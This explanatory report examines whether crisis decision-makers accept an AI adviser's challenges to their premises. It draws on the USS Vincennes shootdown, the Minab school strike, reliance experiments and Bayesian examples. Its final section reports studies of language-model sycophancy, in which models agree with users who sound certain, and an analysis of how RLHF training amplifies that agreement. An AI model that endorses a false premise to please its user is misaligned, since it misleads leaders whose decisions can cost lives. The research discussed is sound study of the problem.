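# Getting decision-makers to accept an AI adviser's challenge to their premise under time pressure

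## What a challenge to a premise is and what a good response looks like

An AI adviser is a software system, often a large language model, that gives assessments to people who keep the final decision. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have brought such systems into their headquarters mainly to gather information faster and propose options. A less familiar use is to challenge what leaders believe is happening. Decisions in a crisis rest on a premise of this kind, such as "this aircraft is attacking", and if the premise is false, a fast and well-executed decision may be worse than none. The difficulty is getting a leader who has only minutes to accept a challenge when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

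### Facts, recommendations and challenges

In an invented case, the power fails at two in the morning across the north of a small country whose larger neighbour is holding a military exercise on the border. The prime minister concludes that the neighbour has attacked the grid and that an invasion will follow. Within fifteen minutes she has called up reserves, closed the airspace, warned her allies and told the air force to prepare a strike on the radars across the border.

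An AI adviser with access to the grid's records could now show her several kinds of message. It could report a new fact, such as the loss of a second substation. It could recommend an action, such as jamming the radars instead of bombing them. Or it could challenge the premise by telling her that the outage may not be an attack, because it began with an overheated transformer and the logs show no intrusion.

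The news about the substation fits what the prime minister already believes, because it looks like more of the same attack. The advice to jam the radars assumes the attack is real and concerns only how to reply. The challenge removes the reason for replying at all. If she accepts it, she has to recall the reserves, reopen the airspace, explain herself to the allies and stop the strike, and if the neighbour really is attacking, she has lost the critical hour. Each order that goes out gives her more to reverse, so the same challenge is much harder to accept at minute twenty than at minute two. Accepting it also means that someone in the room, perhaps the prime minister herself, misread the situation.

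A fact can become a challenge. The transformer's temperature is a fact that could have appeared as one line among forty. It becomes a challenge when a person or system draws the conclusion and connects it to the decision. American intelligence analysts work under a rule that they keep the underlying information separate from their own assumptions and judgements. McMahon (2024), a US government analyst writing for Harvard's Belfer Center, lists this as the third of their tradecraft standards. A premise belongs with the assumptions and judgements, even when everyone present treats it as information.

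In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with 290 people aboard, for an attacker and shot it down. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. On this account, the output was closer to a fact than to a challenge, because Aegis labelled the aircraft and the crew had to weigh the label against their own belief.

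In the other case, a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran. Counts of the dead range from 156 to more than 170. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that a preliminary assessment by US Central Command found that American intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long since become a school. Satellite images contradicted the maps. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis in which a wall separating the school from the base appears between 2013 and 2016. AI's part in the strike is unclear, and officials told the *New York Times* that human error was the likelier cause. As of late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings. Larry Lewis, a former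 government adviser on civilian harm, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that in his experience such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged".

### Four outcomes

Advisers are sometimes wrong, and a leader who abandons a true premise can do as much damage as one who keeps a false one. The lesson of Minab and the *Vincennes* is therefore not simply that leaders should accept more challenges. Each challenge has four possible outcomes, because the premise may be true or false and the leader may keep or abandon it.

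| | Leader accepts and updates | Leader rejects and carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **Challenge correct (premise false)** | Correct acceptance: the prime minister cancels a strike that nothing justified | Failure to follow correct advice, which experiments count as algorithm aversion: the strike goes ahead over a broken transformer |
| **Challenge wrong (premise true)** | Automation bias: she stands her forces down as the invasion begins | Correct rejection: she keeps her defences up |

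*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines the same four outcomes for AI advice in general, calling them correct AI reliance, incorrect self-reliance, over-reliance and correct self-reliance. The scheme only works when the person and the machine start out disagreeing, as they do in a challenge, because an observer who sees them agree cannot tell whether the person relied on the machine. It doesn't cover cases where the adviser never disputes a false premise and people may take its silence as confirmation. Kahn and colleagues count this as automation bias too, an "error of omission" in which people fail to act because the system raised no alert.

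Scoring a single response by whether the premise proved true can be unfair. A prime minister who rejects a challenge backed by little evidence may have judged well and been unlucky if the challenge later proves right. Luck matters less over many challenges, which is one reason to use rates.

The acceptance rate is the easiest measure of leaders' responses to obtain, but the least informative. Suppose an adviser issues 100 challenges, of which 60 are correct. One leader accepts all 60 correct challenges and 10 of the wrong ones. Another accepts only 30 of the correct ones and all 40 wrong ones. Both accept 70 per cent of the challenges, but the first responds correctly to 90 of them and the second to 30.

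*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder example of this. In the experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with the help of an AI system that combined photographs and technical specifications, and the researchers varied how much of the system's working people could see. People who saw a richer display followed the system more often, whether it was right or wrong. The share of correct advice they followed rose from 67.8 to 77.4 per cent, and the share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 43.8 to 35.4 per cent. When the display showed that the photographs and specifications agreed, people took this as proof that the advice was right, although the researchers had arranged the cases so that agreement was unrelated to accuracy.

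Whether such a shift helps depends on how often the adviser is right. The system in the experiment was right 75 per cent of the time, so the gain on correct advice outweighed the loss on wrong advice. If the same shifts held for other advisers, and both kinds of error were equally harmful, the shift would do more harm than good once fewer than about 47 per cent of the advice was correct. An adviser that disputes premises could easily be right less often than that, because most of what leaders believe in a crisis may well be true. The figure is only an illustration, since the experiment involved used-car prices rather than cabinet decisions, but any designer who reports rising acceptance as a success has to show that the adviser is right often enough for it to help.

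### The measures

Most of the measures come from psychology's judge-advisor set-up, in which a "judge" forms a view, receives advice and decides what to do with it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the two most common measures.

- The switching rate is the share of people who drop their initial answer for the adviser's.
- The weight given to advice measures how far someone moves on a continuous scale. It equals (final view − initial view) ÷ (adviser's view − initial view), so 0 means that the person ignored the advice and 1 that they adopted it whole. If the prime minister is 90 per cent sure of an attack, the adviser puts the chance at 20 per cent and she comes down to 55, the weight is 35 ÷ 70, or 0.5.

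Studies of warnings, above all the medication alerts that hospital software shows to prescribing doctors, tend to count from the other side.

- The override rate is the share of warnings after which the person goes ahead anyway.
- The share of overrides judged appropriate is the proportion of those decisions that reviewers, looking back, consider right.

In the example of the 100 challenges, both leaders have an override rate of 30 per cent, but all of the first leader's overrides were appropriate and none of the second's were. The share of appropriate overrides can also mislead, because if 90 of 100 challenges are wrong, a leader who rejects them all unread scores 90 per cent.

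The two rows of the table therefore need separate rates. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) measures how often people follow correct advice and how often they keep their own answer when the advice is wrong. It then divides the rate of following correct advice by the rate of following wrong advice. A result of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often. Mishra and colleagues' figures give a ratio of about 1.2 with both the plain display and the richer one, so the extra information did not help people tell good advice from bad.

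All of this requires a record of what the person believed beforehand. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether reliance on AI was appropriate, and in 20 of them people could answer before they saw the advice. A headquarters that wants the same figures has to log its premises before the adviser comments on them. It can't just ask leaders how much they trust the system, because Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings do not measure whether people rely on it at the right moments.

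### AI advice in headquarters in late 2026

The most widely used military system of this kind in the United States is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines radar, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other data into one picture, and it proposes targets, units and weapons. About 50,000 people used it in January 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that by September, after the war with Iran had begun, a senior Pentagon official put the number above 100,000. Another official credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026).

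NATO has its own version, which reached what the alliance calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. According to NATO (2026), it is accredited for classified networks and cleared for both exercises and missions. M.L.R. Smith writes in *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026) that about 550 people used it in exercises at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre.

These systems deal mostly in facts and recommendations. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the official announcement of a newer American project, describes AI agents that scan intelligence and turn it into options for commanders within seconds. It does not list disputing the commander's reading of events among their functions. Thunderforge, an experimental Pentagon project, comes closer to doing this. Its agents criticise war plans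 and flag weaknesses that human planners have missed, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* report excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*. But there is more time to criticise a plan on paper than a strike already in preparation. The CIA intends to give its analysts AI "coworkers" that compare drafts against tradecraft standards, its deputy director said at an event covered by GovExec (2026). If those checks include the rule on separating information from assumption, they could reveal premises before a report reaches a leader.

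Public discussion of the human role has mostly been about people checking machines, rather than machines checking people. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, argues in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. She is right to worry, but both kinds of checking can be done together. Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, also describes a decline in red teaming, in which people attack their own plans to find weak assumptions, just as the Pentagon brings AI into planning.

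### What clinics, wargames and intelligence history can show about leaders

There is hardly any direct evidence on how presidents and prime ministers respond when an AI challenges their premises. Kahn and colleagues call the evidence on how militaries interact with AI limited, and their own experiment used West Point cadets. Most of the relevant evidence comes from intelligence analysis, clinical decision support (software that warns or advises medical staff) and wargames. These settings differ in ways that determine which findings apply to leaders.

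| | Intelligence analysis | Clinical decision support | Wargames |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed of feedback** | Months or years, sometimes never | Minutes to weeks | Within the game |
| **Frequency of decisions** | Routine assessments daily, warnings of war rarely | Many per clinician per day | A handful per game |
| **Checking the truth afterwards** | Partial, through inquiries and archives | Often possible, through tests, records and the course of the illness | Complete for facts the designers fixed, absent for what a real adversary would have done |
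| **Seniority of those studied** | Analysts, and national leaders in historical cases | Doctors, nurses and pharmacists, many of them junior | Students, officers and officials, seldom serving leaders |

Clinical studies are the best guide to how repeated warnings affect attention, because hospitals can count thousands of warnings and have experts judge whether staff were right to override them. They are less useful as a guide to decisions by heads of government. Changing a prescription rarely means reversing something as large as a military deployment, and diseases don't deliberately mislead doctors as an adversary might mislead a government. Clinicians can also learn from experience which alerts deserve attention, whereas a head of government may face only one such challenge to a premise in a whole term of office.

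Laboratory experiments resemble the decisions of senior staff even less. They can isolate a cause, such as a display feature that changes behaviour, because the experimenter knows the right answer and decides what each participant sees. But 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed relied on novices, commonly on tasks from education, business or leisure. An effect found among novices pricing cars is a reason to test for it among senior staff, but not a basis for estimating how large it would be there.

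Wargames come closest to the real situation because designers can plant a false premise, have an adviser dispute it and watch how senior people respond under time pressure. They can't reproduce the consequences of backing down in public. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) took a group of experts through a scenario in which China blockaded Taiwan and offered them a hypothetical AI assistant. The experts immediately wanted to know how the system worked before they would put any confidence in its proposals. Their discussion suggested that an assistant might reduce groupthink by questioning leaders' assumptions, or worsen it if everyone deferred to the machine. One participant likened its presence to having Henry Kissinger at the table. The discussion is useful testimony about how such people expect to behave, but it doesn't record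 what they did when a machine told them they were wrong.

Only the history of intelligence shows real leaders hearing real challenges, though from human advisers. The record is skewed because inquiries follow disasters. It has many ignored warnings that were correct and few false alarms that leaders rightly dismissed. Challenges that leaders accept are also hard to judge. If the prime minister stands her forces down and no invasion comes, the challenge may have been correct, or her restraint may have persuaded the neighbour to hold back.

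## How far a challenge should move a decision-maker, and how far it does

A leader can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, to work out how much a challenge should change their mind. The calculation requires the leader's confidence in the premise before the challenge, how often the adviser challenges false premises, and how often it challenges true ones, which is called the false-challenge rate.

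### One challenge from two advisers

Suppose the commander of the small country's air force is 85 per cent sure that the blackout is an attack. His AI adviser challenges 70 per cent of false premises and 10 per cent of true ones. In 1,000 decisions of this kind, 150 premises would be false and 850 true. The adviser would challenge 105 of the false ones and 85 of the true ones, so 105 of its 190 challenges would be correct. As a formula:

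chance that the premise is false, given a challenge = (0.15 × 0.70) ÷ (0.15 × 0.70 + 0.85 × 0.10) ≈ 0.55

The commander began with a 15 per cent chance of being wrong and should now put it at 55 per cent. A second adviser that also disputes the 105 false premises, but has a false-challenge rate of 40 per cent, would dispute 340 true ones as well, so its challenge should raise the commander's doubt only to about 24 per cent. The two messages might be identical, but they justify different levels of doubt because the advisers' records differ. The commander can't see those records on the screen unless someone has measured them.

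An adviser's silence is evidence too. The first adviser would leave 810 of the 1,000 premises unchallenged, and 45 of those would be false. Its silence should therefore lower the commander's doubt from 15 per cent to just under 6.

This analysis takes the 85 per cent at face value, which is generous. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports on about 2,000 national security officials whose intuitions were "overwhelmingly overconfident". Overconfidence can reverse the right response to a challenge. Suppose the commander says he is 95 per cent sure. If he is right that often, the first adviser's challenge leaves a 27 per cent chance that he is wrong. If people who say 95 per cent are right only 85 per cent of the time, that chance is 55 per cent.

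### What the mistakes cost

Whether 24, 27 or 55 per cent is enough to stop a strike depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose acting on a false premise loses 10 units, because the air force bombs a neighbour that did nothing, and pausing on a true premise loses 4, because the neighbour gains time. The other two outcomes lose nothing. If p is the chance that the premise is false, carrying on has an expected loss of 10p and pausing has an expected loss of 4(1 − p). Pausing has the lower expected loss when p exceeds 4 ÷ 14, or about 29 per cent.

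The first adviser's challenge is well above that threshold, and the second's is below it. With these costs, and an adviser that catches 70 per cent of false premises, the commander should pause when challenged if the adviser's false-challenge rate is below about 31 per cent, and carry on if it is higher.

A commander with no adviser, who always acts, loses 1.5 units per decision on average. If he pauses whenever the first adviser challenges him, the average loss falls to about 0.8. If he pauses whenever the second adviser challenges him, it rises to about 1.8, so he would do better without that adviser.

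The harm done by a needless pause also changes as a crisis develops. If enemy aircraft are already on their way, a needless pause might do as much harm as a needless strike, and the threshold rises to 50 per cent. Once a needless pause would do more than about 12 units of harm, even the first adviser's challenge no longer justifies pausing. A commander who ignores a good challenge late in a crisis may therefore be reasoning correctly.

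### When the adviser and the staff read the same feed

These calculations assume that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the staff's. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) state the condition formally in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (DGP means "data-generating process", here the hidden workings of an AI). A person who has already looked at some evidence should ask how likely the adviser's message is given both the truth and that evidence. The adviser's average rates are the right ones to use only if its message, for a given truth, doesn't depend on what the person saw.

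Suppose the staff and the adviser both watch the grid through one monitoring feed, and faults in this feed cause half of the commander's false premises. In those cases the adviser sees the same misleading data and challenges only 10 per cent of the time, as often as it would challenge a true premise. In the other half it still challenges 70 per cent of the time. The share of false premises it challenges therefore falls to 40 per cent overall, and a challenge raises the commander's doubt to 41 per cent instead of 55.

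That is still enough to justify a pause. The greater danger comes when the adviser raises no challenge. The chance that the premise is false is then nearly 11 per cent, about twice what the commander would assume if he treated the adviser as an independent second opinion. If the feed caused all his false premises, he would learn nothing from the adviser's challenge or its silence.

Shared evidence can also make a challenge look stronger than it is. The staff may have settled on 85 per cent confidence in the premise after allowing for one doubtful sensor. If the adviser challenges the premise because of that same sensor, the commander's doubt should stay at 15 per cent. Raising it to 55 per cent would count the sensor twice.

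Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves that, when people misjudge how far an AI's information overlaps with their own, an informative AI signal can make their decisions worse. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) adds the person's trust in the AI to a similar model and works out which combinations of machine ability and overlap help and which harm. These mathematical results show that harm is possible, but a headquarters would have to measure the overlap in its own case to learn whether it is likely.

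### When five minutes are worth spending

The commander can also delay briefly to find out more. Suppose he can make a five-minute call to the duty engineer at the substation, who doesn't rely on the shared feed and gives the right answer nine times in ten, whether or not there has been an attack. The table shows the largest loss from the delay, in the same units as before, at which the call is still worthwhile.

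| Situation | Chance that the premise is false | Best choice without the call | Expected cost of that choice | Most the delay may cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge from the first adviser (10% false-challenge rate) | 55% | Pause | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Challenge from the second adviser (40% false-challenge rate) | 24% | Carry on | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Silence from the first adviser | 6% | Carry on | 0.6 | 0.1 |

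The call is worth most to a commander who is close to the 29 per cent threshold, because the answer is then most likely to change a high-stakes decision. The second adviser's challenge is too weak to justify standing down, but it justifies the call if the loss from a five-minute delay is less than 1.8 units. However, this adviser would prompt a call in 445 of every 1,000 decisions, compared with 190 for the first.

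The engineer's independence matters as much as his accuracy. If the check is just another look at the shared feed, it uses up the five minutes and repeats the original error.

### How far people move in experiments

Few leaders will do Bayesian calculations in a crisis, and many don't want the probability estimates they require. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed US national security professionals about why intelligence agencies had not adopted crowd forecasting, and found that one barrier was decision-makers' little interest in such estimates. The Bayesian figures are more useful as a standard for judging whether people changed their views too little or too much.

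In experiments on advice from other people, decision-makers usually move too little. If an adviser's estimate is honest and independent of their own, a reasonable rule is to move about halfway towards it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and reports that people typically move about 30 per cent of the way. It also cites higher figures for machines, about 45 per cent in one set of experiments on algorithmic advice and 54 per cent among general practitioners who received an AI's estimates of cancer risk. Halfway is only a rule of thumb, because an adviser with a much better record than the decision-maker deserves more weight.

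The 0.45 comes from *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019). Participants estimated the probability of events, such as a country facing sanctions after a cyberattack, then received advice and could revise their estimates. According to Boston University's summary of the work, also titled *Algorithm Appreciation*, half were told that the advice came from an algorithm and half that the same advice came from a person. Ordinary people gave the advice more weight when they were told it came from an algorithm. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, which is the choice a challenge presents.

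NSI's *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization* (2019), which summarises a briefing by Logg, reports that national security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than ordinary citizens did, and that this made their forecasts less accurate. This is some of the closest evidence on the people who would use an AI adviser. However, the comparison doesn't show whether they distrusted algorithms in particular or advice in general, and forecasting sanctions at a desk is very different from deciding whether to call off a strike.

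Asking such people which adviser they prefer would not settle the question either. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found that people forecasting geopolitical events preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but that these preferences did not predict whether or how they used the advice.

A newer experiment by Kovach and colleagues measured how far advice moved people at each level of confidence. The researchers showed 377 US residents 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then announced "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. The researchers paid bonuses for accuracy, with the first and second answers equally likely to count. They collected 60,252 pairs of answers from before and after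 the advice.

In 78.6 per cent of the pairs the belief did not change at all. Much of this was harmless, because the AI often agreed with what the person already thought. When it disagreed, the response depended on how sure the person had been:

- People who were at least 90 per cent sure that someone was over 21, and whom the AI contradicted, dropped on average from 97.6 to 77.6 per cent.
- People who leaned only slightly towards "over 21" dropped by about 8 points.

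Bayes' rule implies nearly the reverse. The AI said "under 21" for 70 per cent of the people who were under 21 and 17.5 per cent of those who were over. If its errors were unrelated to the participants' own, the very confident group overreacted, because their confidence should have fallen only to about 91 per cent. On the same assumption, someone starting at 55 per cent should have fallen to about 23 per cent, but the undecided participants barely moved.

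That offers some hope that a confident leader can be shifted. But moving a slider has no consequences, unlike reversing orders, and people who report 98 per cent on a slider may be much less sure than that.

Telling participants how reliable the AI was made little difference to how they revised their beliefs. Half were told that it was right about 76 per cent of the time, and saw its success rates for each age group with every recommendation. They later estimated its accuracy somewhat better than the other half did. About one participant in twelve never changed a belief in 160 rounds, though their first guesses were no more accurate than the other participants'. Printing an adviser's false-challenge rate beside its challenge will therefore not ensure that a leader uses the rate, even though it may determine what the leader ought to do.

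### Radiologists who follow the AI too little and too much

Doctors give a better idea of how specialists behave. In a 2023 study, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz examined how radiologists revised their beliefs about disease in X-rays after seeing an AI's predictions. Kovach and colleagues describe two errors in these revisions. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own, which Agarwal and his co-authors call automation neglect. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same X-ray. Of the 12 models of belief the researchers compared, the one that included both errors fitted best.

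The model multiplies the odds by the strength of the evidence, as Bayes' rule does, but first raises that strength to a power. A power of 1 is correct, and anything less means the person underreacts. The first adviser's challenge is seven times as likely when the premise is false as when it is true. If the commander applied a power of 0.5, his doubt would rise from 15 per cent to 32, barely past the threshold for pausing, instead of to 55. At a power of 0.4, his doubt would stay below the threshold and he would carry on with the strike.

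The two errors partly offset each other. Underweighting the AI makes radiologists revise their judgments too little, while ignoring the overlap between its evidence and their own makes them revise too much. Training that corrected only the first error could leave them overreacting to evidence they had already seen.

Another experiment with radiologists seems to show the opposite. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises work by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggested ratings. The researchers deliberately made the suggestion wrong in 12 of 40 cases. In those cases, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

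Doctors who consistently gave the AI too little weight would not have lost so much accuracy. The tasks differed, and a mammogram rating may leave more room for doubt than some X-ray findings. Neither group represents specialists in general, so it would be unsafe to design an adviser on the assumption that experts will resist it. Experience gave the mammogram readers some protection, but even the most experienced got more than half of the sabotaged cases wrong.

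### What time pressure changes

The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely more on AI advice, as is commonly expected. Results vary partly because some experiments have people form their own view before the advice arrives and others do not.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by working through sets of logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise a poorer or a wrong one. Some participants saw its advice with the puzzle, while others had to answer before seeing the advice and could then revise. Countdown clocks on the screen created time pressure, including one showing the recommended time of 60 seconds per puzzle.

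In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clocks. When the advice came first, they followed bad advice 51 per cent of the time without the clocks and 56 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had worked with the clocks kept hurrying after they were removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which each of 316 people worked either with or without the clocks throughout. When the advice came first, people followed bad advice 41 per cent of the time without the clocks and 59 per cent with them. When they had to answer first, the figures were 36 and 44 per cent, a difference the researchers describe as marginal.

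The AI was still worth having. Without it, time pressure cut people's accuracy score from 66 to 51 per cent. With advice shown first, the score fell only from 77 to 74, and people took 41 seconds per puzzle instead of 76. They copied more of the AI's mistakes, but the AI was right often enough to make up for this.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with an AI's estimates on the screen. In each round, they judged half the images under a ten-second countdown.

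The researchers counted how often participants correctly judged whether the sample passed a 25 per cent threshold, which matters for genetic testing, and then switched to a wrong judgement that matched the AI's. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments (about 7 per cent) both with and without the countdown. In those cases, however, the average estimate was 28 points from the truth with the countdown and 19 points without it. The weight that participants gave to the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the countdown.

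Part of the movement towards the AI in these weights may be ordinary inconsistency, because the pathologists made a fresh estimate after two weeks, and hurried estimates are probably less consistent. Rosbach and colleagues also ran a regression that separates the AI's influence from that of the earlier estimate, and the AI's influence was still larger under the countdown. The countdown probably did increase the AI's influence, but only modestly.

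Other studies conflict on how time pressure affects reliance on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite one by Rice and colleagues in which time pressure increased reliance, and one by Rieger and Manzey in which people relied on automation less when time was critical. The study by Cao and colleagues is the closest to a challenge, because participants always answered before seeing the AI's advice. Swaroop and colleagues report that in this experiment, giving participants less time to study the problem had no consistent effect on reliance, but giving them less time to revise their answers usually reduced it.

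Several of these results fit the conjecture that hurried people keep whatever answer they have first. They would take the AI's answer if it came before they had formed a view, and otherwise keep their own. A challenge always comes after the leader has formed a premise, so time pressure would tend to make the leader keep it. However, the results for people who answered first in Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment went slightly against this conjecture, and none of these experiments involved a decision that was hard to reverse.

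### USS *Vincennes*

The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988 shows how a premise can affect a commander's interpretation of evidence when there are only minutes to decide. The main source is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team compared testimony from the ship's crew with the data tapes from its Aegis combat system.

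The *Vincennes* was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, intelligence had warned of an operation over the 4 July weekend, and Iranian fighters had flown during a sea battle in April. Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds from learning of a possible threat to decide whether to fire.

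| | Data on the ship's tapes | What members of the crew reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| **Transponder signal** | Only Mode III, code 6760, a mode that civilian aircraft use and military aircraft can also use | Mode II, code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s |
| **Altitude** | A steady climb, from 2,500 feet at 44 nautical miles to 13,500 feet when the first missile hit | A descent during the last 15 miles, with several men recalling about 7,800 feet |
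| **Speed near the end** | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |

Aegis had a transponder code and a climbing track, both typical of an airliner, but the crew had to work out from them what the aircraft was. The investigation does not support the claim that Aegis itself had identified the aircraft as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify types of aircraft.

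The F-14 label probably began with an operator's mistake. The sailor responsible for identification left his equipment pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship, and the investigators think he picked up the signal of a military aircraft on the ground. He announced a possible F-14 on an internal voice circuit, and another crew member attached that label to the track on the large display.

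After that, the crew's expectations shaped what they reported. The sailor who passed tactical information to the captain's team called out a falling altitude when his own console must have shown it rising. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as the explanation, in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts data to fit the event they expect. Three others on the same circuit supported the report of a descent, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently. The four reports may therefore have provided little more information than one.

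The unanswered radio warnings were similarly weak evidence. The ship repeatedly warned the aircraft on military and international distress frequencies, and the captain counted its silence against it. But some of the warnings addressed an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14", and the investigators thought the airliner's pilot, busy with his climb, was probably not listening to the international frequency. Silence was therefore likely from either a fighter or an airliner, so by Bayes' rule it should have moved the captain very little.

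The one spoken challenge came about three minutes before the missiles left the ship, when an officer who had seen the aircraft slowly climbing jumped up and told the captain "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge him. He didn't dismiss the possibility altogether, since he held his fire when the aircraft passed the 20-mile point at which he had planned to shoot. But the officer didn't give his evidence, and the reports of a descending F-14 continued.

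The captain was watching the gunboats on the large display, which could not show altitude, and relied on his senior air-defence adviser for the rest. The adviser could have checked the altitude in seconds, because the correct figure was on the console in front of him, but he did not look. He later said that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable.

The officials who reviewed the case disagreed about whether the correct altitude would have saved the aircraft. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the final report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that any single item would have settled the matter, because an attacker could also have come in at 13,000 feet, and an unidentified aircraft heading for the ship would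 still have counted as a possible enemy. The stakes partly explain the disagreement. If the aircraft had been hostile, the captain could have lost his ship by waiting, and more doubt is needed to justify a pause when waiting is that dangerous.

Hours after the shooting, the *Vincennes* was still wrongly reporting that its target had been descending, through 7,800 feet at 445 knots. Crowe's first public account also said the aircraft was diving, and placed it outside its air corridor. The aircraft had in fact been climbing inside the corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported when the investigation came out that August.

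## Making an AI adviser that disputes the right premises

The better of the commander's two advisers disputed 70 per cent of false premises and only 10 per cent of true ones. Those rates are fictional, and an ordinary language model may do much worse. Some models leave most false premises undisputed, but may dispute nearly everything when given a different instruction.

### Why a model may not object

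Leaders in a hurry seldom ask whether their premise is true. The prime minister would probably type "They have taken down our grid, give me options against the radars", and a model that only lists options treats the attack as fact.

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute measured how much such wording affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user against the evidence. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable matters, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta, and turned each into statements of the same claim, from a plain assertion to "I am convinced". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to every version, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the replies for sycophancy. Replies to questions showed almost none, while replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher, and the scores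 rose as the user sounded surer. Because the questions had no clear answers, the experiment doesn't show how often the wording leads a model to a wrong answer.

Newer models still give way to a user who has already decided. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, put 20 personal decisions, from cat names to job offers, to 106 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Saying "I've settled on" an option before asking about it raised agreement by 24 points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. Yet many recent models agree less when the user asks for confirmation. Ending the sentence with "right?" lowered agreement by 28 points in GPT-6.1 Sol and 39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. A developer who tested only that phrase would miss the models' tendency to agree with users who have already decided.

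Training is part of the cause. Developers usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they ask people to compare pairs of a model's answers, fit a "reward model" that predicts which answer people prefer, and adjust the language model towards answers that score well. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the effect of this training on agreement. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

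Suppose a model endorses a false premise 20 per cent of the time before this training, every endorsement scores 1 point more than every correction, and β is 1. The training multiplies the odds of an endorsement by about 2.7, which raises its probability from 20 to 40 per cent. If the model had been nearly sure that the premise was false, and had endorsed it only 1 per cent of the time, the same training would raise that to just under 3 per cent. This training therefore does more damage when the model is unsure, as it often will be in a crisis.

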